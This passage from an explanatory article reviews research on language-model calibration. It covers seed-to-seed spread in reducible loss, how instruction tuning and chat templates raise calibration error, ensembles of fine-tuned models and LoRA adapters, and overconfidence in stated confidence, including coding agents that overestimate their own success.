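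| Family | Parameters | Runs | Average loss | Spread | Visible share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 6 | 0.915 | 0.047 | 8.1% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 8 | 0.588 | 0.030 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide (C4 web text) | 7 million | 3 | 1.064 | 0.038 | 5.3% |
| DataDecide (C4 web text) | 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.510 | 0.021 | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 3 | 0.665 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
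| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 3 | 0.446 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

Both parts of the reducible loss shrink roughly as a power of the number of parameters $N$. The spread, which is the visible part, falls as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0.08 and 0.20, and the invisible part falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.17 and 0.33. By these fits, a model ten times larger has 32% to 53% less invisible loss. The invisible part falls faster than the spread, so the visible share grows with model size. The spread shrinks slowly partly because hard-to-predict tokens make up a growing share of it, and disagreement on those tokens persists longest as models grow.

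Even for the largest Delphi model, though, comparing runs reveals only about a seventh of the reducible loss. The shares depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe. The table uses the highest estimate in the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues considered. With the lowest estimate, the share for the largest Delphi model is about 9%, just above the 8% for the smallest. The law for the spread does not depend on the estimate of irreducible loss.

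Reading reducible loss as missing information also requires the models to be calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested calibration on 45 public base models by fitting corrections that could use only a model's own probabilities. The corrections ranged from a single temperature to a small neural network, and none lowered the loss on held-out text by more than 0.34%. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the gain from a correction is only a lower bound on the calibration error. The test covered only next-token predictions on web text, so the result doesn't carry over to a chatbot's answers.

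Training runs can disagree even when each is calibrated, because each may use information that the others lack. Suppose two independent clues in a passage each indicate the right one of two equally common words 80% of the time. One run uses only the first clue and another uses only the second. Each gives its preferred word a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, yet they disagree on 32% of passages. When the clues agree, the correct probability for the word they indicate is 0.94, and when they conflict, it is 0.5 for each word. Averaging the two runs gives 0.8 and 0.5, which is more informative than either run alone but underconfident when the clues agree.

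### Before and after instruction tuning

Most people use chatbots, which are base models that have been trained further. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions, using the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. They then train it to produce responses that score well with people or automatic checks. Some use reinforcement learning, and others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

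In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured calibration before and after this training. They used MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and took confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. They ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's replies.

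| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy, with template | Base ECE | Tuned ECE, no template | Tuned ECE, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
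| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

On average, tuning raised ECE by 13 points and the template added almost 3 more. The increase was larger on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that ECE on MMLU-Pro was 2% to 7% in seven base models and 33% to 66% in their tuned versions, with little change in accuracy.

The change of objective is a plausible cause. Suppose one answer to a question is right with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and a model gives them in those proportions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none, the model earns $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ points on average. Always giving the first answer would earn 0.6. Training for reward therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 1, whereas cross-entropy would leave it at 0.6. Developers often limit this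 shift by adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Grading can add to the problem, since most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025. This argument applies to every training run and would hold even if only one solution existed.

Comparisons within one model family partly support it. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated.

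Extra training is not harmful in itself. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far a model's outputs fall from a distribution it was asked to follow. This skill is related to calibration but is not the same. In the OLMo-2 family, the error grew at every stage after pretraining. But a Qwen model further pretrained on trillions more tokens, without instructions, did about as well as the model it started from.

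However, the objective can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss and can still harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that instruction tuning makes models overconfident on MMLU regardless of the instruction dataset. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which predicts calibration only on data like the training data, since MMLU questions differ from most instructions. In the same paper, label smoothing during fine-tuning reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same benefit for every combination of model and dataset tested, including questions in several languages.

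Multiplicity can't by itself explain what changed after fine-tuning, because the base models were well calibrated even though their training could also have reached other solutions. Fine-tuning might still create new disagreement between runs. Measuring how much that disagreement contributes would require repeating the post-training of one base model from several seeds and averaging the results. Sanz-Guerrero et al. and Nakkiran et al. compared single released versions, so their results don't show how much it contributes.

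There is evidence that changing how a single model is trained is enough to remove much of the calibration error. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trains models specifically for calibration and tests them on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions. Averaged over three seeds, each tested separately, ECE fell from 33.5% to 14.9% for Mistral 7B and from 17.8% to 11.0% for Llama 3.1. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and switched off about six to eight attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They chose the heads using fewer than 50 labelled examples, and report better calibration on five sets of questions with accuracy unchanged. As with temperature scaling, the success of these corrections does not establish what causes the poor calibration.

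### Ensembles of fine-tuned models

Ensembles are practical when the task is narrow and the models are small. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples also constrains the model less than pretraining does, so separate runs can differ more.

*JUCAL* tested its two-number correction on language models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for six text classification tasks. The models were of five kinds and had 17 to 770 million parameters. Each task came in a full version and one with 10% of the data. The ensembles had 5 or 50 members, added one at a time by choosing the model that most improved held-out NLL. Without any correction, the 50-member ensembles always had a lower NLL than the 5-member ones.

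The part of the uncertainty due to disagreement between members was larger for the small version of all six datasets with 50 members, and of five datasets with 5 members. The part due to the members' own uncertainty showed no consistent trend. We would expect this pattern if more data rule out more solutions. But the size of the effect is hard to interpret, because the members differed in architecture as well as seed and the method had already rescaled their disagreement.

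A single temperature for the whole ensemble improved NLL, but it cannot change how the ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty. Rescaling the disagreement among its members improved that ranking on every task.

Different runs can still all be very overconfident. *Shrome at Touché* (2026) describes four BERT models fine-tuned from different seeds to classify statements about cause and effect. The best temperature for each model was between 2.18 and 2.39, so all four had logits more than twice as large as they should have been. As with image networks, the loss could have caused this.

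Fine-tuned models also have their pretraining in common, which limits how much they can differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the cost of this by training character-level models together for a time and then letting them continue separately, with the data in different orders. If the models share the first $b$ of $T$ units of training, the fraction of the spread they lose is about

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

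Runs that split halfway through training have about 63% less spread than fully independent runs. If they split with a tenth of the training left, the reduction is about 82%, though this extrapolates slightly beyond the tested range. The spread was a further two to four times smaller when training updated only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights that people often use to fine-tune large models with limited computing resources.

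An ensemble of adapters on one base model therefore misses most of the disagreement that separate pretraining runs would show, but it may still be useful for a particular task. In a 2026 study cited by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, Mühlematter and colleagues found that adapter ensembles for classification had good diversity and calibration compared with other methods that also shared a pretrained model.

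### Confidence put into words

People who use a chatbot usually can't see its token probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. The chatbot generates that estimate as text, like the rest of its output, and ordinary pretraining doesn't force the estimate to match the probabilities the model used to choose its answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer, asked whether it was right, and compared two measures of confidence: the probability of the token "true" and a percentage that the model wrote out. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, ECE was 2.7% with the token probability and 17.3% with the written percentage. For the tuned version in chat format, the figures were 11.3% and 41.4%. Written percentages were worse for every version of all six models. An often-cited 2023 study by Tian and colleagues had found the opposite for tuned models, so the result depends on the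 models and on how they are asked.

They also showed each tuned model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as a message from the user. Written confidence was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, and the probability of "true" was 16 points higher. The weights, the question and the answer were identical, so neglected solutions can't explain the difference.

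Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%, but the gap differed greatly between easy and hard questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On the easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions, all but the smallest were underconfident. A model that stated 85% confidence on every question would show this pattern, because its accuracy would change with difficulty while its stated confidence wouldn't.

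To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and then to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The true probabilities came from official life tables. For a margin of one year, average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Over all margins, the five models marketed for reasoning had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for the six ordinary chat models. Each model was a single solution, so a single solution can give very good or very poor stated probabilities on the same task.

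Coding agents, which edit files and run commands to complete a task, were far more overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks, then had each model review the resulting code and estimate the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
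| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A correction fitted afterwards reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex from 42% to 1%, but it could not make the estimates more informative. They barely distinguished successes from failures, with a ranking score of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing.

These three models come from different companies and must differ far more than training runs that differ only in their seed. Yet when Kaddour and colleagues asked them to predict success or failure before any work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, and 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models were asked to look for bugs in finished code, all three agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.
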